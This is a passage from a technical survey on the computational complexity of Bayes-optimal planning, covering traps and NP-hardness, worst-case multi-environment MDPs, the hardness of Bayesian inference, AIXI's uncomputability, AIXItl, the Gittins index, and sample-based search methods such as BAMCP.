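This bound does not depend on the horizon, so it also covers discounted problems that never end. Such problems are undecidable for POMDPs in general, but they are in NP when the possible environments are given as a list of deterministic hypotheses. Bovy and colleagues reach the finite-horizon version of this result by a more general route. If one of several deterministic POMDPs is chosen at random and the agent is not told which, the combined problem is again a deterministic POMDP and therefore in NP.

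### What traps add

The theorems so far concern exactly optimal planning, so they leave open whether a fast algorithm could approach the Bayes-optimal value as the agent becomes more patient. Posterior sampling does this for an explicit list of hypotheses if there are no traps. It fails when there are traps, because an agent that keeps acting on randomly drawn hypotheses will eventually enter one. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment, asked whether any other fast algorithm would succeed. None does unless P = NP. The problem is NP-hard even with deterministic hypotheses, and the smallest error that a fast algorithm can guarantee is at least on the order of one divided by the number of hypotheses.

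The following construction gives a bound of this kind. A machine has $n$ switches, and the agent sets one each day, up or down, in a fixed order. Each hypothesis lists settings that would start the machine, such as "switch 1 up or switch 3 down". As soon as the agent makes a setting on the true hypothesis's list, the machine starts and gives a reward of 1 every day from then on. If the machine has not started after the agent sets the last switch, it breaks permanently.

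Each list of settings is a clause of a logical formula. Until the machine starts, the agent learns only that the machine has not started, so a policy amounts to one setting for every switch. These settings start the machine under exactly the hypotheses whose clauses they satisfy. If the $m$ clauses are equally likely, the highest chance of success is therefore the largest fraction of them that one combination of settings can satisfy.

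For example, there might be two switches and four clauses: "1 up or 2 up", "1 up or 2 down", "1 down or 2 up" and "1 down or 2 down". Every combination of settings satisfies three clauses and fails the fourth, so the agent starts the machine with probability 3/4 at best. If the list omits any one of these clauses, some combination satisfies the other three, and the agent can be certain of success.

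In general, a patient agent can earn an average of almost 1 a day if the formula is satisfiable, and at most $1-1/m$ if it is not. A fast planner that always came closer than $1/m$ to the best possible average would find a satisfying combination whenever one existed, and so would solve an NP-complete problem.

A theorem Johan Håstad published in 2001 strengthens the bound. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to satisfy more than 7/8 of the clauses by any fixed margin, even for satisfiable formulas with three variables in each clause. A fast planner therefore cannot guarantee more than about 7/8 of the achievable reward in the switch problem, however many hypotheses there are. Setting the switches at random achieves 7/8 on average for such clauses, so the limit is exact in this construction.

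This argument depends on the machine failing permanently. If failure only sent the agent back to the first switch, the agent could set every switch up in the first round and every switch down in the second. Each clause contains at least one setting, so the machine would start by the end of the second round. The agent would lose at most $2n$ days of reward, which a patient agent can ignore, and would not have to solve anything difficult.

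Kosoy also stated that it is NP-hard to check whether a prior is learnable, and the switch problem shows why. An agent that knew the true clause could always start the machine, so an agent that does not know it can avoid lasting regret only if a single combination of settings works for every clause. The prior is therefore learnable exactly when the formula is satisfiable. An agent facing possible traps may be unable to determine in reasonable time whether a safe way of learning exists, let alone find one.

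### Guarding against the worst hypothesis

Because a Bayes-optimal agent averages over its prior, it may accept a poor result under one hypothesis in return for good results under others. Researchers studying multi-environment MDPs (lists of MDPs with the same states and actions) often look instead for a policy that does as well as possible under the worst hypothesis. This needs no prior, which is useful when nobody can justify one.

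The best action in the lever example depends on which of the two standards is used. Inspecting first gives the higher average result, but its worst is 9, while the safe lever always gives 10. An agent that guards against the worst case therefore never inspects the machine.

Bordais and Raskin (2026) proved in *Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* that the best worst-case value equals the lowest Bayes-optimal value across all priors. Their theorem concerns the probability of meeting a long-run goal, such as eventually reaching a winning state, but the same relation holds in the lever example. The Bayes-optimal value is 13.5 when both hypotheses are equally likely, and it falls to 10 when the new lever is very unlikely to be good. No prior makes it lower than 10, the value the safe lever guarantees.

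The difference between the standards disappears if success can be made certain or nearly certain. Suppose 100 hypotheses are equally likely and a policy's average failure probability is 0.0001. Its failure probability under any single hypothesis is then at most 0.01, because a higher value would by itself raise the average above 0.0001. The worst failure probability under any hypothesis therefore goes to zero as the average does.

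Bordais and Raskin give the example of a deck that contains either two copies of card 1 and one of card 2, or the reverse. A player who can keep drawing cards and putting them back before guessing which type is more common never becomes certain, but can make the chance of error as small as desired. Deciding whether a multi-environment MDP lets a player make the chance of failure arbitrarily small is PSPACE-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the number of hypotheses is fixed.

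Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that, for total reward over a finite horizon, guarding against the worst hypothesis is also PSPACE-complete, both exactly and to within a given error. Their result allows hidden states as well as unknown rules. Unlike an agent with a fixed prior, an agent guarding against the worst case may have to randomise. In their example, the agent makes only one move, in one of two possible environments. Choosing at random between the best action for each environment guarantees an expected reward of 0.5. Choosing at random between two other actions, neither of which is best in either environment, guarantees 0.75.

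Brice and colleagues show that with $n$ environments, the agent never has to mix more than $n$ deterministic policies, which keeps the worst-case problem in PSPACE. For deterministic environments, Bovy and colleagues use the same idea to show that the problem is in NP, since a computer can check $n$ short policies and then find the best mixture of them.

Planning for the worst hypothesis can be harder than averaging over a prior if the agent has little memory. If its policy may use only the current observation and the time, averaging is NP-complete. Planning for the worst hypothesis is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that lies between NP and PSPACE. The added difficulty arises because the agent cannot remember an earlier random choice, so it cannot pick one complete policy at random at the start and must instead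 randomise separately at every step.

### The Canadian traveller and the encoding of the prior

Complexity is measured relative to the length of the input, so how one writes down the prior can change the result. In the Canadian traveller problem, a familiar example, a driver has a map, but snow may have blocked some of the roads, and the driver learns whether a road is open only on reaching one end of it. The driver aims to minimize expected travel time.

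Suppose a driver can take a six-hour route or try a mountain pass one hour away that has a one-half probability of being open. The mountain route takes two hours if the pass is open and eight if it is closed, because the driver has to come back and take the six-hour route. The average is five hours, so the pass is worth trying. On a real map, the driver also has to consider which other roads come into view along the way.

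If the prior is an explicit list of, say, ten possible snow maps, each map is a deterministic hypothesis, and the problem is in NP by the argument about splitting groups. But a prior may instead give each road an independent probability of being open. Twenty numbers, one per uncertain road, then describe a prior over about a million maps. A policy may need separate instructions for a large share of these maps, in which case it no longer has a short description. Dror Fried and colleagues proved in 2013 that this version is PSPACE-complete, even though every map is deterministic.

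| How the problem is written | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| List of hypotheses with random transitions, short horizon | Does some policy reach a given average reward? | PSPACE-complete |
| List of deterministic hypotheses | Does some policy reach a given average reward? | NP-complete |
| List with a fixed number of hypotheses | Can some policy succeed with certainty, or come as close as desired? | In P |
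| Independent probability for each road | Is some policy's expected travel time low enough? | PSPACE-complete |

"Short" in the first row means, as it does for POMDPs, at most polynomial in the length of the rest of the description. A horizon of a billion steps takes only ten characters to write in ordinary digits. Sabbadin and colleagues note that State Disambiguation is probably no longer in PSPACE when the number of tests is written this way. They can place it only in EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory.

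The memory needed for planning also depends on how the probabilities are written. Bordais and Raskin's algorithm can approximate the value of a long-run goal in polynomial memory if the probabilities are written in unary, which makes a number's length proportional to its size. With ordinary digits, the algorithm may need exponential memory. Both results apply whether the planner averages over a prior or guards against the worst hypothesis.

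Many learning programs store a count for every possible transition, starting from a few imaginary observations, instead of using a list or a set of separate yes-or-no facts. If the online shop starts with one imaginary sale and one imaginary refusal, and then sees three sales and seven refusals, it puts the probability of the next sale at 4/12, or one third. The two starting counts represent a prior over infinitely many hypotheses, one for each possible rate of sales.

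Finite-horizon planning with counts is still in PSPACE if the horizon is short, because a computer can evaluate the possible histories one at a time. The hardness proofs for lists do not carry over directly, because they rely on hypotheses that link the effects of different actions, as a clause links several switches. A prior made of counts usually treats each combination of state and action as independent. Independence alone does not make planning easy, as the Canadian traveller problem shows. But for slot machines with independent payouts and discounted rewards, a method called the Gittins index finds the Bayes-optimal choice by scoring each machine separately.

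## How hard it is to form the beliefs, and why AIXI cannot be computed

The hardness results for planning assume that the agent already has its belief state. In the online shop, updating that state takes one line of arithmetic because the agent knows how likely a sale is under each hypothesis. Agents often don't know these probabilities. An agent may know exactly how its evidence came about and still be unable to compute quickly how likely that evidence was under each hypothesis.

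Computer scientists first studied this problem in Bayesian networks, which describe many uncertain variables by stating how each depends on a few others. A network of 100 yes-or-no variables may need only a few hundred numbers, while a full table of their joint probabilities would need $2^{100}$. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that computing exact probabilities from such a network is NP-hard. A network can encode a logical formula by using some variables as fair coins, others to record whether each clause is true, and a last one to record whether the whole formula is true. The probability that the last variable is true is the fraction of coin results that satisfy the formula, so it is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

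Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. An estimate within a fixed percentage of the true probability would still distinguish a probability of zero from a positive one. An estimate within a fixed distance of it, such as 0.4, is easy to get by simulating the network many times, unless the agent has observed something rare. For example, the agent might learn that the formula came out true and estimate the probability that the first coin landed heads. Some satisfying assignment has heads if the estimate is 0.5 or more, and tails if it is lower. The agent could then fix that coin to match and repeat with the next until it had a satisfying assignment, if one exists.

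Evidence that comes from other reasoners can be even harder to interpret. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) considers a group of Bayesian agents who want to know whether some statement is true. Each agent receives one private piece of evidence, then repeatedly announces which answer it finds more likely and hears only its neighbours' announcements. The first announcements reveal the private evidence, so an agent can add it up. Later announcements also reflect what the neighbours heard from their own neighbours, and these sources may overlap. Working out the third announcement is already NP-hard, and over many rounds the problem is PSPACE-hard.

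Unlike the 1987 reduction for POMDPs, this one does not depend on an exact threshold. Hązła and colleagues show that an agent cannot quickly tell whether it should be almost certain that the statement is true or almost certain that it is false. They also note that the problem is easy when the evidence follows a bell curve and the agents announce their full beliefs instead of a yes or no.

### Reading a signal when one knows how it arose

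Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, asks whether interpreting evidence is hard even when everything else about a decision is simple. The possible states, actions, prior and payoffs are all fixed. The agent sees a signal and has a full description of the circuit that produced it from the true state and some random bits. It can run the circuit forward as often as it likes. But the likelihood of a signal depends on how many settings of the random bits lead to it, and 100 bits have $2^{100}$ settings. An investor is in this position if they understand how a company's records, managers and auditors produce its published accounts but don't know how likely those accounts would be if the company were in trouble.

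Liu proves that if P ≠ PP, a polynomial-time rule can always pick the Bayes-optimal action only when one action is best in every state, which makes the signal irrelevant. The lever example has no such action, because the new lever is best if it is good and the safe lever is best otherwise.

The proof is a reduction from MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a formula. In the lever example, suppose that inspection shows the letter A or B instead of a coloured light. The machine sets the formula's variables at random and checks whether the formula is true. If it is false, the machine shows A with probability 1/4 when the new lever is good and 3/4 when it is bad. If the formula is true, these two probabilities swap. Let $z$ be the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. An agent that started with even odds and sees A should then believe that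 the lever is good with probability

$$\tfrac14(1-z)+\tfrac34 z=\tfrac14+\tfrac z2$$

The new lever is worth 20 times this probability and the safe lever is worth 10, so the new lever is better exactly when $z$ is above one half. A single choice of lever therefore answers the majority question. (Liu's full construction adds a few random branches to rule out ties.)

As in the 1987 reduction, a mistake here can have very little effect on reward. With 100 variables, choosing the wrong lever may reduce the reward by less than $10^{-29}$ units, so the more important question is whether the agent can quickly find an action that is good enough.

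Liu's second theorem concerns rules that guarantee some fraction of the best expected payoff after every possible signal. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic rule can guarantee a larger fraction than ignoring the signal and always taking the same action. In a simple example with two states and two actions, the payoff is 1 if the action matches the state and 1/2 if it does not. Always taking the same action guarantees half of the best payoff, and guaranteeing even 51 per cent is intractable. The same argument gives a threshold of one half in the lever example, because the safe lever earns 10 out of a possible 20 if the new lever is good and 10 out of 10 if it is bad.

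The proof for two states uses two formulas and a circuit that tries a random assignment. In state 1 the circuit shows A only if the assignment satisfies formula 1, and in state 2 only if it satisfies formula 2. Suppose that a rule with a guarantee above one half responds to A with the action for state 1. Formula 2 then cannot be the only satisfiable one, because A could occur only in state 2 and the agent would get just half of the best payoff. So if either formula is satisfiable, formula 1 is, and formula 2 can be discarded. To solve a satisfiability problem, one makes two copies of the formula, sets the first variable to true in one and false in the other, uses the rule to eliminate one copy, and repeats this with the next variable. After 100 choices, a formula with 100 variables is reduced to a single assignment, which is easy to check.

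An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two actions earns 3/4 on average in either state, so randomising raises the threshold to 3/4. Doing better than that is still intractable unless RP = NP. RP is the class of problems that a fast randomised algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering "yes", though it may wrongly answer "no".

### Doing well on average

The signal A in the last proof may be extremely rare, so an agent that misreads it may lose almost nothing on average. A more lenient standard is the average payoff over all signals. If the two states are equally likely, an agent that ignores the signal earns 3/4 of the highest possible average in the matching problem. In the lever example it earns 10 out of 15, or 2/3. Liu shows that no fast rule can guarantee a larger fraction of what a Bayes-optimal agent would earn from the same signals, unless BPP = SZK.

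BPP is the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. SZK includes the problem of telling whether two randomised circuits produce nearly the same outputs or very different ones. In the proof, the signal comes from one circuit in state 1 and from the other in state 2. If the outputs differ widely, the signal reveals the state and a good rule must earn a high payoff. If they are nearly the same, no rule can earn much more than 3/4. Measuring the rule's payoff on a sample of signals therefore shows which case holds. The assumption that BPP and SZK differ is stronger than P ≠ NP, but several cryptographic systems depend on it.

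This proof needs circuits with exponentially many possible signals. If there are only a few, the agent can run the circuit many times for each state, count how often each signal appears, and use the frequencies as likelihoods. In the matching problem with ten possible signals, about 8,700 runs per state are enough, by Liu's bound, to reach 95 per cent of the best average with 99 per cent confidence. With 1,000 signals, the bound is about 500,000 runs per state. If the signal is an arbitrary string of 100 bits, there are too many possible signals for this kind of sampling to be feasible.

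| What the rule must guarantee in the matching problem | Achievable without reading the signal | Anything better is intractable unless | Does having few signals help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best action after every signal | No | P = PP | No |
| A fraction of the best payoff after every signal | 1/2 | P = NP | No |
| The same, with random choices | 3/4 | RP = NP | No |
| A fraction of the best average payoff | 3/4 | BPP = SZK | Open question |
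| The same, but only with high probability | 3/4 | BPP = SZK | Yes |

Sampling cannot provide the guarantees in the first three rows because a rare signal may never turn up in the sample. All five rows describe the worst case over circuits, but many real sources of evidence have likelihoods that are easy to compute.

### AIXI

Liu's agent considers a fixed number of states, whereas AIXI considers every computable environment, including those whose programs run for an extremely long time before producing any output. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents it as a mathematical definition of the problem of artificial intelligence that leaves out computation time.

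In each cycle, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a percept $e$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r$. A hypothesis $\nu$ is a program that gives the probabilities of percepts for any sequence of actions. Its prior weight is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $\nu$, so a hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe has 1,024 times less weight. AIXI predicts with the weighted sum of all hypotheses:

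$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_t\mid a_1\ldots a_t)$$

It then chooses the action that maximises expected discounted reward, given the history $h$ of everything it has done and seen:

$$V(h)=\max_a\sum_e \xi(e\mid h,a)\,\big[r+\gamma V(hae)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for BAMDPs, with the history in place of the state and the belief.

AIXI needs little evidence to learn, but its definition puts no limit on the computation behind each step. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor a very large number. AIXI would need to learn almost nothing to read the message, because the decryption rule has a short description. Applying the rule means factoring the number, which by definition takes AIXI no time.

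No program can compute AIXI's policy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose some program computes it. An environment could then run that program to predict AIXI's actions. It gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program predicts, and a reward of 1 forever once the agent deviates. This environment is computable, so AIXI's prior gives it some weight $w$ above zero. As the zeros accumulate, AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, and the value it expects from continuing falls below $w$. Deviating is worth at least $w$, because it gives the maximum reward forever if this environment is the true one. AIXI must therefore eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

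### Ideals that a program can approach

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. The arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by how many alternating "there is" and "for every" clauses it takes to define them. "This program stops" takes one, because it means there is a step at which the program stops. "This program stops on every input" takes two.

A problem is limit computable if some program can keep producing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer. For example, whether a given program stops is limit computable, because a second program can run it and guess "no" unless it stops, then switch to "yes". In general, though, nobody can tell whether the current guess is the final one. Whether a program stops on every input is not even limit computable.

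Leike and Hutter argue that any model of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable. An ordinary computer cannot approach a model beyond that level however long it runs, so they conclude that such a model would be "useless to guide practical research". The requirement is weak because it sets no bound on how long a program's guesses take to settle. Some defenders of ideal agents still reject it, arguing that a standard can be correct even if nothing can approach it.

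One of the two obstacles to making AIXI limit computable is ties between actions, which also made discounted POMDP planning undecidable. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program's estimates of them may keep overtaking each other, so its choice may never settle. Accepting a small loss again removes the problem, because the program can keep its current choice until another looks better by a fixed margin.

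The other obstacle comes from AIXI's original definition, which counts only rewards in futures that never end. Some programs in the prior stop producing percepts, which amounts to the environment ending. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever without further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI takes the second action. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses a definition that counts every reward the agent receives, as the equation for $V(h)$ above does. With this change, AIXI takes the first action, which is the sensible choice, and near-optimal behaviour becomes limit computable.

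| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within a fixed margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, counting every reward | Uncomputable; limit computability open | Limit computable |
| AIXI, original definition | Not limit computable for some programming languages | Not limit computable for some programming languages |
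| Seeks information instead of reward, over a finite horizon | Limit computability open | Limit computable |

Leike and Hutter's theorems are narrower than their unqualified claim that AIXI is not limit computable. For the definition that counts every reward, they prove this only for an agent in a specially built environment, not for AIXI's own mixture of hypotheses. For the original definition, their proof uses a specially chosen programming language to measure the length of hypotheses.

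They also adapt BayesExp, an agent designed by Tor Lattimore that explores whenever it expects to learn enough and otherwise acts like AIXI. Their version is limit computable, and in every computable environment its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero. The shortfall is measured from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already broken the lever machine, its shortfall is zero because no policy can earn anything from then on.

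### AIXItl

Limit computability does not make AIXI usable. Hutter notes that the guesses converge extremely slowly and proposes a computable substitute called AIXItl, which competes only with programs of at most $l$ bits that use at most $t$ steps per cycle. A simpler idea would be to limit the hypotheses in the same way and then plan by brute force. But such a planner has to go through every sequence of actions and percepts up to its horizon, and Hutter points out that a brute-force chess player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly. AIXItl searches through policies instead:

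1. Before acting, it goes through every string of a chosen length $l_P$ and keeps those that are valid proofs of a certain kind. Each must prove that some program, which outputs an action and an estimate of future reward in every cycle, never overestimates the reward that AIXI's prior would predict for it.
2. It discards programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining program for up to $t$ steps. A program that does not finish gets an estimate of 0.
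4. It takes the action that comes with the highest estimate.

The proofs prevent a program from being chosen because of an inflated estimate. These proofs are possible because one can approach AIXI's expected reward from below by running more and more hypotheses for longer and adding up their contributions.

The preparation takes on the order of $l_P^2\,2^{l_P}$ steps, and each cycle takes on the order of $2^l t$. If the programs are 100 bits long (about 12 characters of text) and each runs for a millisecond, a single action would take about $4\times10^{19}$ years. The preparation would take far longer, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

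In every cycle, AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. This guarantee covers only provable estimates of reward, not the reward itself. A program may choose excellent actions but have no proof that they are good, and AIXItl would then select a worse program with a higher provable estimate. Hutter doubts that highly capable programs could choose well without some form of justification, but concedes that this justification might not translate into a provable estimate in reasonable time. Switching programs between cycles can also cause problems, much as a chess player may struggle to take over someone else's game halfway through.

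## What can be approximated, and under which assumptions

AIXItl is so general that nobody could run it. Practical methods cover fewer problems or come with weaker guarantees.

### Independent bandits and the Gittins index

In a bandit problem with independent arms (slot machines), the agent learns only about the arm it pulls. With ten arms and 100 possible beliefs about each, there are $10^{20}$ combinations of beliefs, far too many to solve the Bellman equation directly. In 1974, John Gittins and David Jones showed that with discounted rewards the agent acts Bayes-optimally if it scores each arm as if the others did not exist, then pulls the arm with the highest score. The agent can therefore solve ten problems with 100 beliefs each instead of one with $10^{20}$.

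An arm's score, its Gittins index, is the fixed daily income that the agent would find exactly as attractive as the arm. More precisely, the agent is indifferent between taking that income forever and pulling the arm at least once, with the right to switch to the income later. As a formula,

$$\nu=\max_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\big]}$$

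where $\tau$ is the time at which the agent stops pulling, which may depend on the rewards so far.

Suppose the lever machine has no inspection option and a bad new lever breaks only itself, so the safe lever keeps working. A fixed income of $\nu$ a day is worth $10\nu$. Pulling the new lever first is worth 20 if it is good. If it is bad, the agent gets nothing today and switches to the fixed income tomorrow, which is worth $9\nu$. The new lever's index is the $\nu$ that makes the two options equal, $10\nu=\tfrac12\cdot20+\tfrac12\cdot9\nu$, or about 1.82. The safe lever's index is 1, so the agent should try the new lever, even though both levers pay 1 a day on average. The new lever's index is 0.82 higher because the agent can switch after learning that the lever is bad.

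*The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives an example in which looking only one step ahead leads an agent to open boxes in the wrong order. The agent has an open box worth 10 and may open two more for 1 each, but can keep only one reward. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2, box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5, and otherwise they are empty. Box 1 would be the better choice if the agent could open only one. But opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, is worth 11.4 on average, against 11.3 for starting with box 1. A box's index is the guaranteed reward at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. It is 12 for box 1 and 13 for box 2, so opening the box with the higher index first gives the better order.

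A proof by Richard Weber shows why separate scores are enough. In the proof, the agent pays a fee for each pull of an arm. The fee starts equal to the arm's index, so the agent can at best break even on that arm. The fee drops to match the index whenever the index falls below it, and otherwise stays the same. The agent cannot make an expected profit on any arm, so its expected reward is at most the fees it pays. Because each arm's fees never rise and depend only on that arm's history, total discounted fees are highest if the agent always pulls the arm with the highest fee. An agent that does this also breaks even, because it never leaves an arm whose index is above its fee. Its expected reward then equals the largest possible total of fees, so no policy can do better.

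The argument fails if arms change while the agent is not using them, which makes the problem a restless bandit. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 10 once and arm B gives a reward of 8 once. If both arms stay available, the agent should pull A first, for a discounted total of 10 + 0.9 × 8 = 17.2. If B expires after the first pull, following the index and pulling A first yields only 10, while pulling B first yields 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1999 that finding the best policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard.

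The original lever problem violates the conditions in two other ways. The arms are not independent, because a bad new lever also destroys the safe one, and the agent can learn about the new lever either by pulling it or by inspecting it. Scully and Terenin list a version of the box problem with optional inspection among those the index solves only approximately.

### Searching the tree of futures

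In most BAMDPs the agent's actions also change the state, and no such index is available. An agent that discounts future rewards can still ignore the distant future and search the tree of possible outcomes up to a finite horizon. Sparse sampling (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) simulates only a few next states for each action and averages their values. With two actions and ten samples for each, searching five steps ahead takes about 3 million simulated transitions, regardless of the number of states in the environment. Searching 44 steps ahead, which covers 99 per cent of the discounted total in the lever example, takes about $2\times10^{57}$, because the number of transitions grows exponentially with the horizon.

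Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, concentrate the search on promising futures. Their algorithm, Bayes-adaptive Monte Carlo planning (BAMCP), repeats four steps until its time runs out:

1. Draw one hypothesis from the agent's current beliefs.
2. Simulate a run in which that hypothesis is true. In every history $h$ that earlier runs have visited, choose the action with the highest $Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\ln N(h)/N(h,a)}$. Here $Q$ is the average reward that followed action $a$ in earlier runs, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried actions.
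3. On reaching a new history, add it to the tree and finish the run with a simple default policy, stopping when discounting makes further rewards negligible.
4. Update the averages for all the actions taken along the way.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average, sees what happens, updates its beliefs and starts a new search.

Like posterior sampling, BAMCP draws one hypothesis for each simulation, but its simulated choices depend only on what the agent would have seen by that point. In the lever problem, inspecting in a simulated run produces a green light if the drawn hypothesis is "good" and a red light if it is "bad". The average return approaches 20 after green and 10 after red, so the average for inspecting approaches its true value of 13.5. Among the runs that reach the same history, hypotheses appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities, so the algorithm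 never needs to apply Bayes' rule inside the tree.

In tests by Guez and colleagues, BAMCP averaged a reward of 965 on a maze problem, compared with 818 for the best earlier method. On an easier problem, it was only slightly ahead, at 388 to 386. It could also handle an infinite grid, because it samples only the parts of a hypothesis that a simulated run uses.

Guez and colleagues prove that BAMCP's estimate converges to within a chosen error of the Bayes-optimal value as the number of runs goes to infinity. They also give a rate of convergence, but it applies only after enough runs, and they don't bound how many that is. A later paper, *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014), acknowledges that BAMCP has no finite-time guarantee.

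The selection rule in step 2, known as UCT, can take extremely long to find the best plan. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) studies a chain in which leaving at the first step gives a reward slightly below 1, each later exit gives less than the one before, and only reaching the end gives 1. UCT keeps choosing the early exits. For a chain of 16 steps, the paper's recursion implies that UCT needs more than $10^{7500}$ runs before it first reaches the end, although there are only 65,536 sequences of 16 actions. (The paper prints a larger figure for this length, which the recursion does not support.) BAMCP's default policy would sometimes reach the end of such a short chain by chance, so the figure does not apply directly to BAMCP. But no improvement to the algorithm is likely to make it fast on every BAMDP, because the switch problem shows that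 even approximate planning is NP-hard when there are traps.

### A bonus for rarely tried actions

Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, avoid searching over future beliefs altogether. Their agent has a prior made of counts, earns between 0 and 1 per step and cares about the next $H$ steps. At each step it solves an ordinary MDP that uses its current average estimate of the transition probabilities and replaces the reward with

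$$r(s,a)+\frac{2H^2}{1+n(s,a)}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried action $a$ in state $s$, including the imaginary observations in the prior.

The bonus is large enough to cover anything the agent could gain by learning. One more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total, and Kolter and Ng use this bound to show that the agent never underestimates the Bayes-optimal value. The overestimate shrinks as the counts grow. So at any time, the agent is either acting almost optimally or likely to try something it has rarely tried, and the second case can occur only a limited number of times.

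With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of Bayes-optimal on all but about

$$\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}$$

steps, up to a constant factor. Kolter and Ng tested the method on a chain with five states, two actions and $H=6$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound allows 47 million exceptional steps even before the logarithm and the constant. Learning was much faster in practice, and the best results came from replacing $2H^2=72$ with 2.5.

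The theorem does not limit when the exceptional steps occur, and one of them may be irreversible. It compares the agent on each step with the best policy from its current situation, so if the agent breaks the lever machine on the first day, only that step counts as bad, much as in the guarantee for BayesExp. The bonus makes such accidents more likely because, with $H=10$, an untried action can have a bonus of nearly 200, while the agent can earn at most 10 in ten steps. If there are no traps, a patient agent can ignore a fixed number of bad steps. But in the switch problem the first $n$ choices determine the outcome, and a guarantee of this kind would allow all of them to be bad.

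A nearly Bayes-optimal agent may also never find the best policy for the true environment. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and another always gives slightly less than 3/4. After an unlucky run on the first arm, the agent may switch to the second and never go back. Kolter and Ng prove that for any exploration bonus that shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, there is a problem where this happens with probability above 0.15.

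### Problems with few beliefs

Planning over beliefs is unnecessary once the agent knows which hypothesis is true, because it can then follow the best policy for that MDP. Arumugam and Singh (2022), in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, define a policy's information horizon as the first step by which an agent following it is guaranteed to have identified the true hypothesis. The information horizon of a BAMDP is the largest such value across all policies. If it is 5 and the agent will act for 1,000 steps, the agent needs to plan over beliefs for only the first 5 and can solve each hypothesis's MDP separately for the rest.

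The information horizon is often infinite, even for easy problems. It is infinite in the lever problem because an agent that always pulls the safe lever never learns whether the new one is good, although inspecting would reveal this in one step. It is also infinite when observations are noisy, as in the shop, where no number of sales makes the agent completely certain. Arumugam and Singh acknowledge that taking the worst case over all policies may be too strict and suggest using a smaller set.

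Another approximation rounds beliefs to a finite grid, which can turn near-certainty into certainty. If rounding changes the probability of any event by at most $\delta$, the resulting policy loses at most $4\delta(H-1)H^2$ in expected total reward over $H$ steps. For $H=10$, keeping this bound below 1, a tenth of the highest possible total, requires $\delta$ to be less than 1/3600. A grid this fine has at least 2 million points for three hypotheses and more than $10^{27}$ for ten.

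An agent may never encounter most possible beliefs. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong measure a problem's difficulty by its covering number, the smallest number of balls of a given radius needed to cover every belief the agent could reach. Their algorithm searches the tree of possible futures. When it reaches a belief close to one it has already evaluated at the same depth, it reuses that value. For a fixed error and discount factor, its running time is polynomial in the covering number.

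In the benchmark problem Tag, a robot hunts for a moving target on a grid of 29 cells. The problem has 870 states, but the robot always knows its own position, so it is uncertain only about which of the 29 cells the target is in. An algorithm from 2005 found a good policy in less than a minute, and a later one by Hsu and colleagues took less than five seconds. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that on several small benchmarks the covering number was a far better guide to difficulty than the number of states.

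The same effect helps with BAMDPs because the agent always sees the state. With $N$ hypotheses, a belief consists of only $N$ probabilities, and the bound by Hsu and colleagues shows that at most $|S|(N/\delta)^N$ balls of radius $\delta$ cover the beliefs. Approximate planning therefore takes polynomial time for any fixed $N$, even when there are traps. But $N$ appears in the exponent, so the method is useful only when there are few hypotheses.

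Hsu and colleagues prove that planning remains NP-hard when only the beliefs reachable under an optimal policy have a small covering number. Planning becomes easy if someone supplies a suitable set of these beliefs, so the hard part is finding that set.

### Informative observations

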